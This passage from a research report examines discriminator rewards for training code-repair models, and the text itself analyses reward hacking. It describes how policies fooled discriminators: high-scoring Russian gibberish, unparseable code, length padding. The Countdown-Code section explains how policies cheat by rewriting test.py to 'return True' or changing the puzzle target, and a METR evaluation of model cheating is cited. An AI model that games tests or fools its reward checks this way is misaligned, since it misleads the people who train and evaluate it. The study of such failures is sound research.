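| | Pass with minimal edit | 33.7 | 34.3 | 68.0 |
| 3B, Verilog | Pass | 45.9 | 47.9 | 52.6 |
| | Pass with minimal edit | 34.1 | 18.6 | 37.4 |

The results were most striking for the larger model on Verilog, where test-only training raised the pass rate by 11 points but made minimal fixes rare. With the edit penalty, the model passed just as often, and nearly every passing fix was minimal. Like the discriminator in VARL, the penalty in PRepair kept the gain in accuracy and prevented the rewriting.

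The edit penalty also made the smaller model's Python fixes less varied. With ten attempts per bug, the model solved 86.5% of bugs before training, 88.4% after test-only training, and 81.1% after training with the penalty. With the penalty, its ten attempts must have been nearly identical, since a single attempt already solved 79.1%. The penalty's coefficient also needs tuning. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the larger model's pass rate on Python from 91.2% to 88.8%, and Ke and colleagues say the best settings vary between datasets. VARL multiplies two scores, so it has no such coefficient, but its discriminator has several settings of its own.

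Other researchers, including Zhu and colleagues, have found similar benefits on different data. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) used changes from real pull requests to Rust projects, although language models had rewritten the functions to be edited. The researchers multiplied a score for building and passing tests by a score for small changes, which roughly halved the size of the edits by Olmo3 7B, a small open model. The edits also shrank on tasks that the model solved both before and after training, so the reduction didn't come only from unfinished work. *BoostAPR* (2026) includes a capped penalty for large edits in the scores used to train its reward models.

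These results come from different models, bugs and measures, so they can't show which method is better. PRepair's Python test uses 164 short functions into which people had inserted subtle errors, so a small fix always exists. Contest submissions can use the wrong algorithm, which takes a large edit to fix. Even then, a fixed penalty on edit size pushes the policy towards the smallest edit that passes, such as a special case for the one input that fails. A co-trained discriminator would in principle lower the reward for such edits once the policy overused them. A trainer could get part of this effect without a discriminator by penalising only edits larger than the human fix, but that would again require human fixes.

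A reward can also combine hand-written measures with weights learned from human examples. *Mapping Language to Programs using Multiple Reward Components with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghosh and Srivastava, 2021) does this for programs that list the steps of household tasks, such as making coffee, with learned weights for properties such as repetition and overlap with the human program. Human raters gave the results 3.50 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.41 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and preferred them in 144 of 250 comparisons.

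Neither Jain and colleagues nor Damani and colleagues report that anyone has used their reward in a deployed coding model. In their survey, Masud and colleagues advise trainers to base rewards for code generation on running the code whenever possible. They also describe Posterior-GRPO, which adds a learned score for the model's reasoning but counts that score only if the code works, much like VARL's gate.

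To justify using a discriminator for bug fixing, researchers would need to train the same model on the same RunBugRun examples with VARL's reward and with a tuned edit penalty, then have programmers compare fixes of equal size. None of these researchers report that comparison. If the programmers showed no preference, the edit penalty would be the better choice, since it needs no second network and avoids the risk of rewarding a superficial trait as if it were human style. If they preferred VARL's fixes, the discriminator would have learned something about human code that edit size doesn't capture.

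## How policies have fooled code discriminators

In two experiments, a policy earned high scores from a code discriminator for plainly bad code. In one, a small model learned to write buggy programs that the discriminator mistook for correct ones, and it ended up producing text that wasn't code. The other experiment, RLCF, also included versions trained with only half of the reward.

### A policy trained to write convincing bugs

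In a 2025 Stanford course project that was not peer-reviewed, three students trained Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B to turn correct programs into buggy ones. They wanted bugs that are hard to spot, because a coding model can learn from pairs of nearly identical right and wrong programs. They took the problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with reference solutions and tests, and kept 385 training problems with solutions under 256 characters.

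The students' discriminator, which started from the same model, learned to label reference solutions 1 and buggy programs 0. The first buggy programs came from mechanical rules, such as swapping two variables or deleting a line, and the students added the policy's own bugs as training went on. Most of the buggy programs were human-written solutions with a small change, so the discriminator had to detect the bug rather than signs of a machine author.

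The students also reversed the role of the tests. VARL pays only for programs that pass, whereas this reward favoured programs that fail, and a program that didn't compile counted as a failure. For a failing program $y$, the reward was

$$-\log\bigl[(1 - D(y))(1 - s(y)) + \epsilon\bigr]$$

where $s$ measures how many characters the program shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Apart from $\epsilon$, this is the sum of $-\log(1-D)$ and $-\log(1-s)$. A program that passed the tests earned $D + s - 3$, which is never more than −1.

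A policy rewarded for human-likeness can in principle converge once its code matches human code. In the Stanford project, code that matched perfectly would have been correct, and the reward penalised correct programs, so training had no stable end point. The run is therefore better evidence of how a policy can fool a discriminator than of how often this would happen under a reward like VARL's.

Early in training, the policy's discriminator reward recovered after each discriminator update. Recovery became harder over time, and the policy collapsed permanently near step 1,950, after about four hours. By then it had written about 15,600 programs at eight per step, or roughly 40 for each problem.

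The students think reward hacking probably caused the collapse. During training, the policy answered a problem about the area of a triangle by repeating the function header and adding a string of meaningless Russian characters. The discriminator, which had been trained only on code, gave this a high score. The students found that such output was a good indicator that collapse was near. Although the gibberish could also have been a symptom of a policy already breaking down, the high score supports their explanation, because PPO makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

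The students had saved both networks before the collapse, and used the saved discriminator to compare the policy before and after reinforcement learning. On the training problems, the policy's failing programs had a mean score of 0.03 before reinforcement learning and 0.17 after. Bugs made by the mechanical rules averaged 0.05. The policy had become better at fooling the discriminator, but still usually failed to fool it. Programs that passed the tests, usually unchanged copies of the reference, averaged 0.67. The standard deviation of the failing programs' scores after reinforcement learning was 0.29, so a minority of high scores probably accounts for much of the 0.17.

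The higher scores also made little difference to how useful the bugs were for training. A model trained to prefer the reference solutions over the policy's bugs solved 42.0% of the test problems on its first attempt, compared with 41.5% when trained with the rule-made bugs and 36.5% with no extra training.

### RLCF with half of its reward

RLCF's discriminator is closer to a human-likeness reward, because it learned to tell the policy's Java programs from the original ones. Jain and colleagues trained one version of CodeT5 with only the discriminator and another with only the compiler, and published one program from each. Both programs were supposed to add three integers and print "bust" if the sum was at least 22 and "win" otherwise. The discriminator-only version wrote a program that closely resembled the reference but contained plain errors, and the compiler-only version wrote nonsense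 that passed every static check.

The discriminator-only failure affected more than one program. Without compiler feedback, the policy moved far from its starting point despite RLCF's KL penalty, and compilation errors rose sharply. Errors were also much more common when the compiler still penalised broken programs but training no longer cut them off at the first error. One likely reason is that the compiler penalty then applied to the whole program, including parts unrelated to the error.

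The compiler-only failure also fits the earlier results on short Java exercises. After compiler-only reinforcement learning, CodeGen solved fewer problems in a hundred attempts than before, even though the share of its programs that compiled rose from 61% to 72%, about the same as with the full RLCF reward.

These experiments show three ways to raise a discriminator's score without writing better code. A policy can produce text unlike anything in the discriminator's training data, write code that looks good but doesn't work, or exploit the discriminator between updates. A fourth way, making changes that barely affect the embedding, follows from how code encoders work, but neither experiment tested it.

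### Text the discriminator has never seen

Training doesn't determine how a discriminator scores text that appears in neither the human-written nor the generated examples, so such text can score high by accident. The Russian characters are an observed case of a policy exploiting this.

The students' formula rewarded such accidents heavily. A bug with their average scores, 0.17 from the discriminator and 0.95 for similarity, would receive 0.2 + 3.0 = 3.2. Suppose that a header followed by nonsense has a similarity of only 0.3, which adds 0.4 to its reward. It would receive more than the ordinary bug if its discriminator score were above 0.94, and at 0.999 it would receive 7.3. The discriminator's part of the formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is the softplus reward from the theory section, which Damani and colleagues rejected because it has no upper limit. The students capped the total reward at 10, which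 is too high to affect this example. They also used a KL penalty, but it did not prevent the collapse.

The most direct remedy is to give no reward to programs that don't compile or, in Python, don't run. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) used this rule in a similar task, where one model learned both to write bugs and to fix them. A bug counted only if the program ran and failed at least one test. Programs that stopped with a syntax error or an undefined name earned −1, so the Russian text would have received the lowest possible reward.

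The check takes time, and Jain and colleagues describe code analysis as a potential bottleneck. They trained only on standalone programs to keep it manageable. The check can also miss unfamiliar text in a comment or string, because such text may not affect whether the program runs. A correct repair followed by a comment in Russian would presumably pass VARL's gate too. The trainer could prevent this by removing comments before scoring, but then the reward couldn't encourage good comments.

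The edit-distance term, $-\log(1-s)$, was partly meant to prevent this kind of hacking by keeping outputs close to valid code. The students say it also made early training more stable, because it was less noisy than the discriminator's score. However, it biased the policy towards tiny edits. When the students sorted the saved policy's 385 outputs by hand, 154 had code commented out, 103 had a renamed variable and 62 had a changed constant. Some had more than one of these changes. The students point out that the term discouraged reordering statements or subtly changing control flow, which might have fooled the discriminator better. Nine of the outputs still contained gibberish.

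The students suggest training the discriminator on non-code examples as well, or adding a second output that predicts whether a text is valid code, but they tested neither. The second idea has a precedent in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (2022), which added a small classifier to a code generator and trained it on labels from a compiler. But a policy might also fool a learned validity check, so such a check makes most sense where running a real compiler is too slow.

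The students' system already added failing outputs to the discriminator's training data, which should have included the gibberish once it appeared. This evidently didn't stop the collapse, perhaps because the discriminator learned from those outputs too late. Non-code examples collected before training would avoid the delay, but only for the kinds of text that trainers guessed the policy would produce.

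### The look of correct code without the function

This exploit appeared in RLCF's discriminator-only programs and in the Stanford project, where the policy replaced the final square bracket with a round one in a function that converts a list of tuples. The discriminator gave the result a high score, although Python can't parse it.

Any code editor would flag this bug. The students say that people would also find it hard to see, which may be true of a reader skimming the code. But the bug is not subtle, and a high score for such a program shows that the discriminator missed an error that a parser detects immediately.

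A compile check therefore removes the crudest cases. Only tests can catch a program that runs but gives the wrong answer, such as the original `moving_average`, which loses the last value. In VARL's discriminator-only run, the edits were small and accuracy didn't change, which suggests that this exploit doesn't depend on broken syntax.

An edit-distance term makes the problem worse if nothing checks whether the code works. Under the Stanford formula, changing one character of a 150-character solution would earn about 5.0 for similarity alone, regardless of the discriminator's score. A repair policy rewarded for small edits without such a check would have a similar incentive to return the buggy program almost unchanged.

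### The time between discriminator updates

In the Stanford run, the policy's discriminator reward rose while the discriminator stayed fixed. This observed rise is harder to interpret than the Russian text. The students say the policy exploited the discriminator between updates. Some of the increase could also have come from bugs that really were harder to detect, and a later update would lower the score for those too. An independent judge, such as a programmer or a second discriminator, would have to examine the bugs to tell the two explanations apart.

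The students paused updates to the discriminator when its mean score for generated code over the past ten steps fell below 0.4, and resumed them when the mean rose above 0.6. Between those values, they left updates on or off as before. The rule was meant to keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy, because supervised training improves a classifier faster than reinforcement learning improves a policy.

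In the three-style example from the theory section, the discriminator's mean score for the policy's programs starts at 0.29, so this rule would pause the discriminator's updates. The policy would then shift towards small edits. Updates would resume once the policy made about 65% small edits, 18% medium edits and 17% rewrites, which brings the mean to 0.61. The share of small edits would still be below the human share of 80%, so the pause would do little harm.

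Pausing the discriminator's updates does more harm if the policy finds a trick. Suppose the discriminator gives ordinary policy outputs 0.05 and outputs with a certain odd comment 0.95. Updates would not resume until the comment appeared in about 61% of outputs. VARL's rule, which updates the discriminator only when its accuracy is below 80%, would resume updates sooner. If the discriminator classified everything else correctly and accuracy were measured on equal numbers of human and generated programs, updates would resume once the comment appeared in more than 40% of outputs. Both rules let the discriminator fall behind to give the policy a usable signal, and neither resumes updates while a trick is still rare.

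This may have contributed to the Stanford collapse. The saved policy's failing programs had a mean score of 0.17, far below the threshold for pausing. If scores during training were similar, the discriminator was probably not learning when the policy began exploring new ways to raise its reward. The students do not say whether updates were paused at that point, so this is a guess.

Like VARL, the students' system had a replay buffer, which mixed old and new bugs in the discriminator's training data. They found that this made the discriminator's scores more stable across updates. The drawback is that a new trick makes up only a small part of each batch at first.

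A discriminator can also lag behind the policy from the start if it gets no warm-up. In RLCF, skipping the warm-up cut the number of problems CodeT5 solved in a hundred attempts from 32 to 26. Jain and colleagues suggest that the untrained discriminator was easier to fool, though they did not measure how often the policy fooled the discriminator with or without warm-up. The warm-up adds a training stage.

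### Changes that barely affect the embedding

If a code encoder gives two programs nearly the same vector, they will usually get nearly the same score, so the reward does little to steer the policy toward the better one. *Condor* (Liang and Zhang, 2024) reports that discriminators have trouble with small differences in code details when they choose the most reliable of several generated programs without running them. This finding supports the idea, but it doesn't show a policy exploiting the weakness during training.

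A policy might have been able to exploit RLCF's encoder, because the encoder's triplet loss pulled together the embeddings of solutions to the same problem. If that loss had worked perfectly, the policy could have filled its programs with needless checks without lowering its discriminator reward. RLCF's separate penalty for unused variables would catch only that kind of clutter.

A trainer could test for this before reinforcement learning starts by taking some human programs, making one edit to each that a reviewer would reject, and measuring how much the discriminator's scores change. If the scores hardly change, the reward can't discourage that edit.

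Liang and Zhang propose training the encoder to separate programs that differ only in details, which works against RLCF's aim of treating equivalent programs alike. They also propose adding intermediate versions of code, from while it was being modified, to the discriminator's training data. A collection of finished programs doesn't include these versions, so a record of them is needed.

Another option is to embed the edit instead of the whole program. Choi and colleagues did this when they rewarded realistic bugs. They computed the difference between the correct program and the buggy one, embedded it with a frozen code encoder, and measured its similarity to the five closest edits in a collection of 900 reference bugs. A one-line change makes up a large part of this difference even when it is a small part of a long function. The method needs a known original program, which is available when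 fixing bugs but not when writing new code. They did not compare it with embedding whole programs, so its advantage is plausible but unmeasured.

Their embedding-similarity reward was also deliberately weak. They subtracted a running average, clipped the result and gave it a weight of 0.2, while a bug of suitable difficulty received a reward of 1. The model's average success at fixing bugs rose from 29.1% to 30.9% with the similarity reward, and to 36.1% when it also practised on the reference bugs. They report no collapse like the one at Stanford. But their model had 14 times as many parameters and their reward excluded programs that didn't run, so it's unclear how much the weak similarity reward contributed to this difference. They also didn't ask people whether the bugs looked realistic. They show that similarity to the reference bugs increased during training, but the policy was rewarded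 for increasing it.

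## How classifier rewards failed in text and robotics

Researchers have used discriminators to train text generators and robots far more often than to train code models. Many of the failures they found involve properties that unit tests don't measure, such as the length of an output, so requiring generated code to pass its tests would not prevent them.

### Length as a shortcut

Besides bug fixing, Damani and colleagues used VARL to train an eight-billion-parameter model to write stories. The demonstrations were 25,000 stories people posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. In place of tests, a language model compared each new story with the human one and picked the better. When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories oscillated widely during training.

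The theory predicts such swings when the discriminator lags behind the policy. Suppose human stories average 600 words and the policy's average 400. The discriminator can tell many of them apart by scoring longer stories higher, and until its next update it may score an 800-word story above a 600-word one. The policy's average then overshoots to 800, the retrained discriminator scores longer stories lower, and the stories shrink again.

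Damani and colleagues made training more stable by showing the discriminator a short description of each story, written by another language model, that covered features such as plot, style and tone. The judge also gave the policy higher scores. A similar description of a patch, such as "extends the loop by one step", would hide the patch's length and blank lines, as well as its variable names and comments unless the trainer asked for them. It would also require an extra language model call for each of about a thousand candidates per round.

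In bug fixing, preferring small edits is a shortcut that mostly matches reviewers' judgments. Length is a worse guide for new programs because its link to human authorship can reverse between programming languages, as it does in the SemEval data.

A comparison of frozen and co-trained discriminators in chat shows how extreme a length exploit can become. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, the "teacher". Their method, GAD, uses a discriminator that learns to score the teacher's response to a prompt above the student's, so it distinguishes between two language models rather than between human and machine text.

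For the frozen version, Chi and colleagues first trained a student on the teacher's responses for one epoch, then trained a discriminator on that student's outputs for two epochs and froze it. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, close to the training cap of 1,536. The teacher averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. Chi and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking when the discriminator kept learning alongside the student.

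Freezing the discriminator made almost no difference in RLCF, but RLCF limited responses to 384 tokens, so its policy had no room for an exploit of this size. GAD also had a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, but it evidently did not protect the version with a frozen discriminator.

Co-training prevented the runaway growth in response length, but the students' average length still did not match the teacher's. The table gives average response lengths in tokens on the main test set.

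| Student | Before training | Supervised, on teacher's responses | GAD, co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 329 | 320 | 395 |

On the main test set, the responses of GAD's students were 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's, and they were also longer on three other test sets. Chi and colleagues say that GAD keeps the student's original length distribution, but all five students' responses became longer on the main test set. The table may understate this growth because, for each run, the researchers picked the checkpoint that GPT-4o rated highest among those with an acceptable response length, which excluded any checkpoint with very long responses.

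GPT-4o was also told to consider the level of detail, which could favour longer responses. In almost every comparison, human annotators preferred GAD's responses to those of the other versions more than half the time. This gives some independent support, though the annotators may like detail too.

The length exploit would probably work for code too, since padded programs can still pass VARL's gate. A trainer can easily check for it by plotting the lengths of passing programs and human-written ones throughout training.

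### Rewards that depend on the number of steps

In robotics, summing rewards over an episode can bias a robot towards longer or shorter episodes. GAIL scores every action and trains the robot to maximise the total for the episode, which may end when the robot finishes the task or falls over. Kostrikov and colleagues described this bias in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018).

The bias depends on the sign of the reward. GAIL's usual reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, so every extra step raises the total. A common alternative, $\log D$, is always negative, so every extra step lowers the total. Suppose an expert completes a task in three steps, and a robot can copy the expert, delay for ten steps or fall over immediately.

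| Behaviour | Steps | $D$ at each step | Sum of $-\log(1-D)$ | Sum of $\log D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 3 | 0.5 | 2.08 | −2.08 |
| Dawdling | 10 | 0.3 | 3.57 | −12.04 |
| Falling over | 1 | 0.2 | 0.22 | −1.61 |

The discriminator ranks the behaviours correctly at each step, but the robot gets the most total reward by dawdling under the positive reward and by falling over under the negative one. The reward $D$, which VARL uses, would also favour dawdling, by 3.0 to 1.5, if the trainer summed it over steps.

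Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator assign a reward to the state after an episode ends, so that an agent that stops early neither loses later positive rewards nor avoids later negative ones. Another remedy is to make all episodes equally long. Chirra and colleagues used 1,000-step episodes for simulated robots but did not fix the length for simple video games, where doing so made performance much worse.

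VARL avoids the bias because it scores each finished program once, regardless of length. The bias would return if a trainer scored every token and summed the scores. A 60-token repair that scored 0.7 per token would get a total of 42, while a 300-token rewrite that scored 0.2 per token would get 60. Averaging the token scores would fix this. The same problem arises with coding agents if the trainer scores each turn, because an agent can add turns by running more commands or making more edits than the task needs.

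Length can also affect training when the trainer scores only the finished program. Some versions of GRPO divide an output's contribution to the update by its length. The update then corrects each token of a bad 1,000-token output a tenth as much as each token of an equally bad 100-token output, so training discourages long failures less. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) removed this division in *Escaping the Verifier* because they found that it introduced bias.

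### Irrelevant details and unfamiliar situations

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), Zolna and colleagues trained robot arms from camera images. Their discriminators could tell the expert's recordings from the robot's by irrelevant visual details, such as background objects, so the resulting reward gave the robot little information about how to do the task.

To fix this, they used images in which the expert and the robot should be indistinguishable, such as the first frames of an episode, before either has done anything useful. They constrained the discriminator to do no better than chance on these images, which pushed it to rely on what happened later.

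Code has many equivalents of a distracting background, including the stray language names and standard opening lines that detectors used. A trainer could adapt the remedy by having the policy copy human programs without changing them. If the discriminator could tell the copies from the originals, it would be using traces of how the policy prints code, which are unrelated to how it fixes bugs. The trainer would have to inspect those traces before deciding which ones the reward should ignore. A blank line at the end of the file is harmless, but reviewers dislike it when a policy reformats other lines while copying them, so the reward should continue to discourage that.

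A robot's discriminator can also score unfamiliar situations incorrectly, much as the Stanford discriminator did with gibberish. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* that a learned reward can extrapolate poorly when a robot strays far from the demonstrations.

FA-OPD gives the robot two signals from a teacher network, which learns from the demonstrations and keeps training alongside the robot. The teacher scores how expert-like each action is and proposes its own action in every situation the robot reaches. The training objective rewards high scores and penalises the squared distance between the robot's action and the proposed one. In tests on navigation, handling objects and walking, the two signals together worked better than either alone.

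For code, a trainer could continue some supervised training on human fixes during reinforcement learning. This would be a weaker anchor than the robot's, because human fixes don't include examples of how to continue after the policy has written an unusual first line. A closer equivalent would need a second model to supply next tokens for the policy's unfinished programs. Wan's squared distance would not work there, because tokens have no natural distance between them.

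### Too much optimisation against one score

Even a fairly good reward model can mislead a policy that optimises it for too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained policies on the imitations. For reinforcement learning, they found that the true reward roughly followed

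$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_0)}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the imitation's errors reduce it later.

The values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. The derivative of the true reward is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, which with these values is zero when $\log d = 1$. The true reward therefore peaks at 1.36, when $d = 2.7$. It falls to 0.98 at $d = 5$ and to zero at $d = 7.4$, beyond which the policy is worse than when it started. The score that the policy is optimising can keep rising throughout.

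GAD's results with a frozen discriminator suggest a similar pattern, although Chi and colleagues did not measure it against $d$. A detector of machine-written text is also a frozen discriminator, and researchers have defeated such detectors by training language models against them.

A small $d$ does not guarantee safety, because a policy can learn to use a trick in every output without moving far from where it started. If the starting policy uses the trick in a fraction $p$ of its outputs, and the trained policy always uses it but otherwise behaves the same, the KL divergence between them is $\log(1/p)$. For a trick that appears once in a thousand outputs, this is 6.9, so $d$ is 2.6. With the illustrative coefficients, the policy could put the same odd comment in every program before reaching the supposed peak.

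The same calculation shows why a KL penalty may not prevent it. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty for adopting the habit everywhere would reduce the policy's reward by only 0.07. If the comment raised the discriminator's score from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain would be much larger than the penalty.

In their story-writing experiment, Damani and colleagues trained policies on the judge's verdicts alone, with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The largest weight kept the stories more human-like but limited the improvement in their win rate. Even then, the stories were less like human ones than VARL's in features such as tone and pacing. They think this is because the penalty applies to single tokens, while style is a property of the whole text. However, the token divergences add up to the divergence between whole outputs, so a better explanation seems to be that a stylistic habit adds little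 to the penalty.

Training on the judge's verdicts alone also made the stories monotonous. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overly descriptive, a fault that was almost absent with the other training methods. But a stronger judge, which the policy had not trained on, still rated these stories slightly above VARL's. Its ratings therefore showed no overoptimisation, though a reader who wanted variety would see it in how alike the stories were. Similarly, a maintainer might approve a policy's patches one at a time and only later notice that they all add the same unnecessary helper function.

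The general warning applies to code, but the formula's coefficients don't transfer. Gao and colleagues studied frozen models that predict preferences, whereas a discriminator predicts authorship, and one trained alongside the policy keeps changing, so no single curve describes the whole run. To find where a model's code quality peaks, a trainer would have to save the policy at several points and have programmers review samples from each. The trainer could use the KL divergence to help decide when to save, but would need the reviews to tell whether the code had improved.

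### Training the policy and its critic together

Retraining the discriminator is the main defence against overoptimisation, but it makes training less stable. Cai and colleagues studied this problem in RARO, which learns from expert answers alone, without a verifier. One language model serves as both policy and critic. As the policy, it writes an answer. As the critic, it reasons about that answer and an expert's, then either tries to identify the expert's or declares a tie.

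The critic earns 1 for correctly identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Both earn a smaller reward when the critic declares a tie. In the best settings Cai and colleagues found on one mathematics dataset, a tie earned the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.60. Guessing at random would earn the critic 0.5 on average, so it does better to declare a tie unless it has at least a 55% chance of being right. Ties also keep the policy's rewards from becoming random once its answers are as good as the expert's.

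On an arithmetic puzzle, RARO reached 54.4% accuracy, close to the 57.7% from training with a verifier and above the 40.7% from supervised training on expert answers. On harder mathematics, the seven-billion-parameter model reached 57.5%, well below the 66.2% with a verifier but above the 49.3% of the best other method without one.

By contrast, VARL's discriminator did not improve bug-fixing accuracy when used without tests. One likely reason for the difference is that RARO's critic can reason before deciding and has an expert answer for comparison. In mathematics, the two answers often end in different numbers, so at least one must be wrong. Two bug fixes can have different text and both be right, so comparing them would reveal less. RARO's results are a reason to try a reasoning critic on code, but they don't justify dropping the tests.

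Cai and colleagues removed one part of RARO at a time and retrained their smallest model on the harder mathematics.

| Version of RARO | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No ties | 38.6 |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic does not reason | 35.9 |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 |

Each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the benefit of sharing one model could be due to chance. The replay buffer, which supplies half of the critic's training pairs from earlier in the run, seems to matter most. Without it, the policy cycled through a fixed set of ways to fool the critic, reusing old ones once the critic no longer detected them. This is the best evidence so far for VARL's similar buffer, though it comes from mathematics tasks.

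Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested the same idea on GAD. They replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from a pool of 4,096 recent ones. Average scores from three language-model judges rose by one to two percentage points over ordinary GAD. In one run of each method, they also counted how often the student fooled the discriminator into scoring its response higher in most pairs. This happened six times with ordinary GAD and once with the pool.

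The discriminator in ordinary GAD was correct about 89% of the time on average, so the student's responses remained easy to tell from the teacher's. Stable training therefore doesn't imply that a policy's code will become indistinguishable from human code. In the analysis by Ma and colleagues, the pool helps only if it reduces random error by more than the bias that old comparisons add.

Other GAD experiments are relevant to choosing a discriminator for code. Training the discriminator on pairs of responses to the same prompt worked better than training it to classify single responses, as VARL does. On the main test set, the three-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 with pairs and 47.9 without them. A discriminator larger than the student did not help. Chi and colleagues did not report results for a smaller one, so it remains unclear whether a compact code encoder could keep up with a much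 larger policy.

Warming up the discriminator mattered more. Without it, the seven-billion-parameter student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below supervised training alone. RLCF lost much of its advantage in the same way, so this result probably carries over to code.

None of these measures made adversarial training stable on every task. Cai and colleagues found that RARO's rewards stayed steady in mathematics but oscillated in poetry writing. Its results on held-out poetry prompts also oscillated, although they improved overall. The researchers don't know whether the swings reflect a real variety of good poems or a fault in the training. Code style has the same ambiguity, because a bug often has several acceptable fixes, and a critic that scores one fix highest may score another highest after its next update.

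## Whether a discriminator can stop a model from cheating on tests

Models also cheat on tests, though this report has so far treated only the discriminator as the part of the reward that a policy might exploit. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR was estimating the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives the estimate as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

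Damani and colleagues tested a discriminator as a safeguard against cheating on tests. If cheating is rare in the demonstrations, it is a sign that the policy wrote an output, and the discriminator can lower that output's reward. This worked very well in their one experiment, but the cheat was unusually easy to see.

### A puzzle with an editable test

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built the task for studying reward hacking. The policy gets a few numbers and must combine them by arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It receives the puzzle in a file called `solution.py`:

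```python
numbers = [2, 29, 54]
target = 56
expr = None  # edit this!
```

One correct answer is `54/2 + 29`. A second file, `test.py`, contains a function that checks whether the expression uses every number once and equals the target. The policy has to return both files, so it can change either.

This lets the policy cheat in two ways. It can replace the body of the test with `return True`, so that any expression passes. Or it can leave the test unchanged and change the puzzle, for example by setting the target to 85 and answering `2 + 29 + 54`.

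The proxy reward is 1 if the returned solution passes the returned test. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. Damani and colleagues define the hack rate as the average difference between them:

$$\text{hack rate} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_{\text{proxy}} - R_{\text{true}}\bigr].$$

A policy that passes its own tests 97% of the time and solves 1% of the puzzles has a hack rate of 96%. This measure slightly understates hacking, because an output that rewrites the test but also solves the puzzle adds nothing to the rate, and one that solves the puzzle but miscopies the test lowers it.

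### VARL's result

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 15,000 puzzles and evaluated it on 800. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, so the discriminator learned to recognise o4-mini's answers, not human ones. About 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen on the full set of demonstrations, using supervised learning, and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

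With the tests as the only reward, the policy soon learned to rewrite `test.py` instead of doing the arithmetic, and its hack rate ended above 96%. With VARL's reward, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the hack rate was about 1%, or eight of the 800 puzzles. Damani and colleagues got close to the same accuracy when they trained the same model directly on the true reward. Supervised fine-tuning and discriminator-only training also led to little cheating, but neither improved accuracy much.

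VARL's policy started to cheat around step 30 and then stopped. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the policy had written the code, so the reward for cheating fell.

The formula for the best possible discriminator predicts both the rise and the fall in cheating. Suppose that early in training, 5% of the policy's passing outputs cheat, compared with 10% of the demonstrations. Because cheating is more common in the demonstrations, a cheating output scores 0.67 and an honest one 0.49, so the discriminator would encourage cheating. If half of the policy's passing outputs cheat, the scores become 0.17 and 0.64, and the discriminator would discourage it.

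### Why the KL penalty did not help

A simpler safeguard would be a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model, which rarely cheats. Damani and colleagues trained models using only the test reward, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the hack rate stayed above 96% each time. VARL had a weight of 0.001 in this comparison.

As with the stories, they blame the penalty's focus on single tokens, because a cheating output shares most of its tokens with an honest one. The two diverge when the policy writes `return True` instead of the first line of the real check, and the tokens after that are predictable again.

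Here too, the penalty's small size seems a better explanation. If the fine-tuned model cheats in 1% of its outputs, always cheating lowers the policy's reward by only 0.046 at the largest weight. Cheating raises its average test reward from about 0.2 to nearly 1, so the weight would have to be about 0.17 to cancel the gain. A penalty that large would probably also prevent the policy from learning much arithmetic. The discriminator can remove almost all the reward for cheating without lowering the reward for honest answers.

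The reference model was also a poor anchor, because it had learned from demonstrations that contained cheating. Khalifa and colleagues found that even a little cheating in the fine-tuning data can have a large effect. Their data also came from o4-mini, and 1.2% of the examples contained cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat when it went straight into reinforcement learning, but when it was fine-tuned on this data first, it ended up cheating in 96% of its outputs.

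### Why multiplying worked and adding did not

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the discriminator's score to the test result instead of multiplying the two. This made little difference in bug fixing, but adding did much worse on Countdown-Code, because a cheating solution still got the full reward for passing the tests, however low the discriminator scored it.

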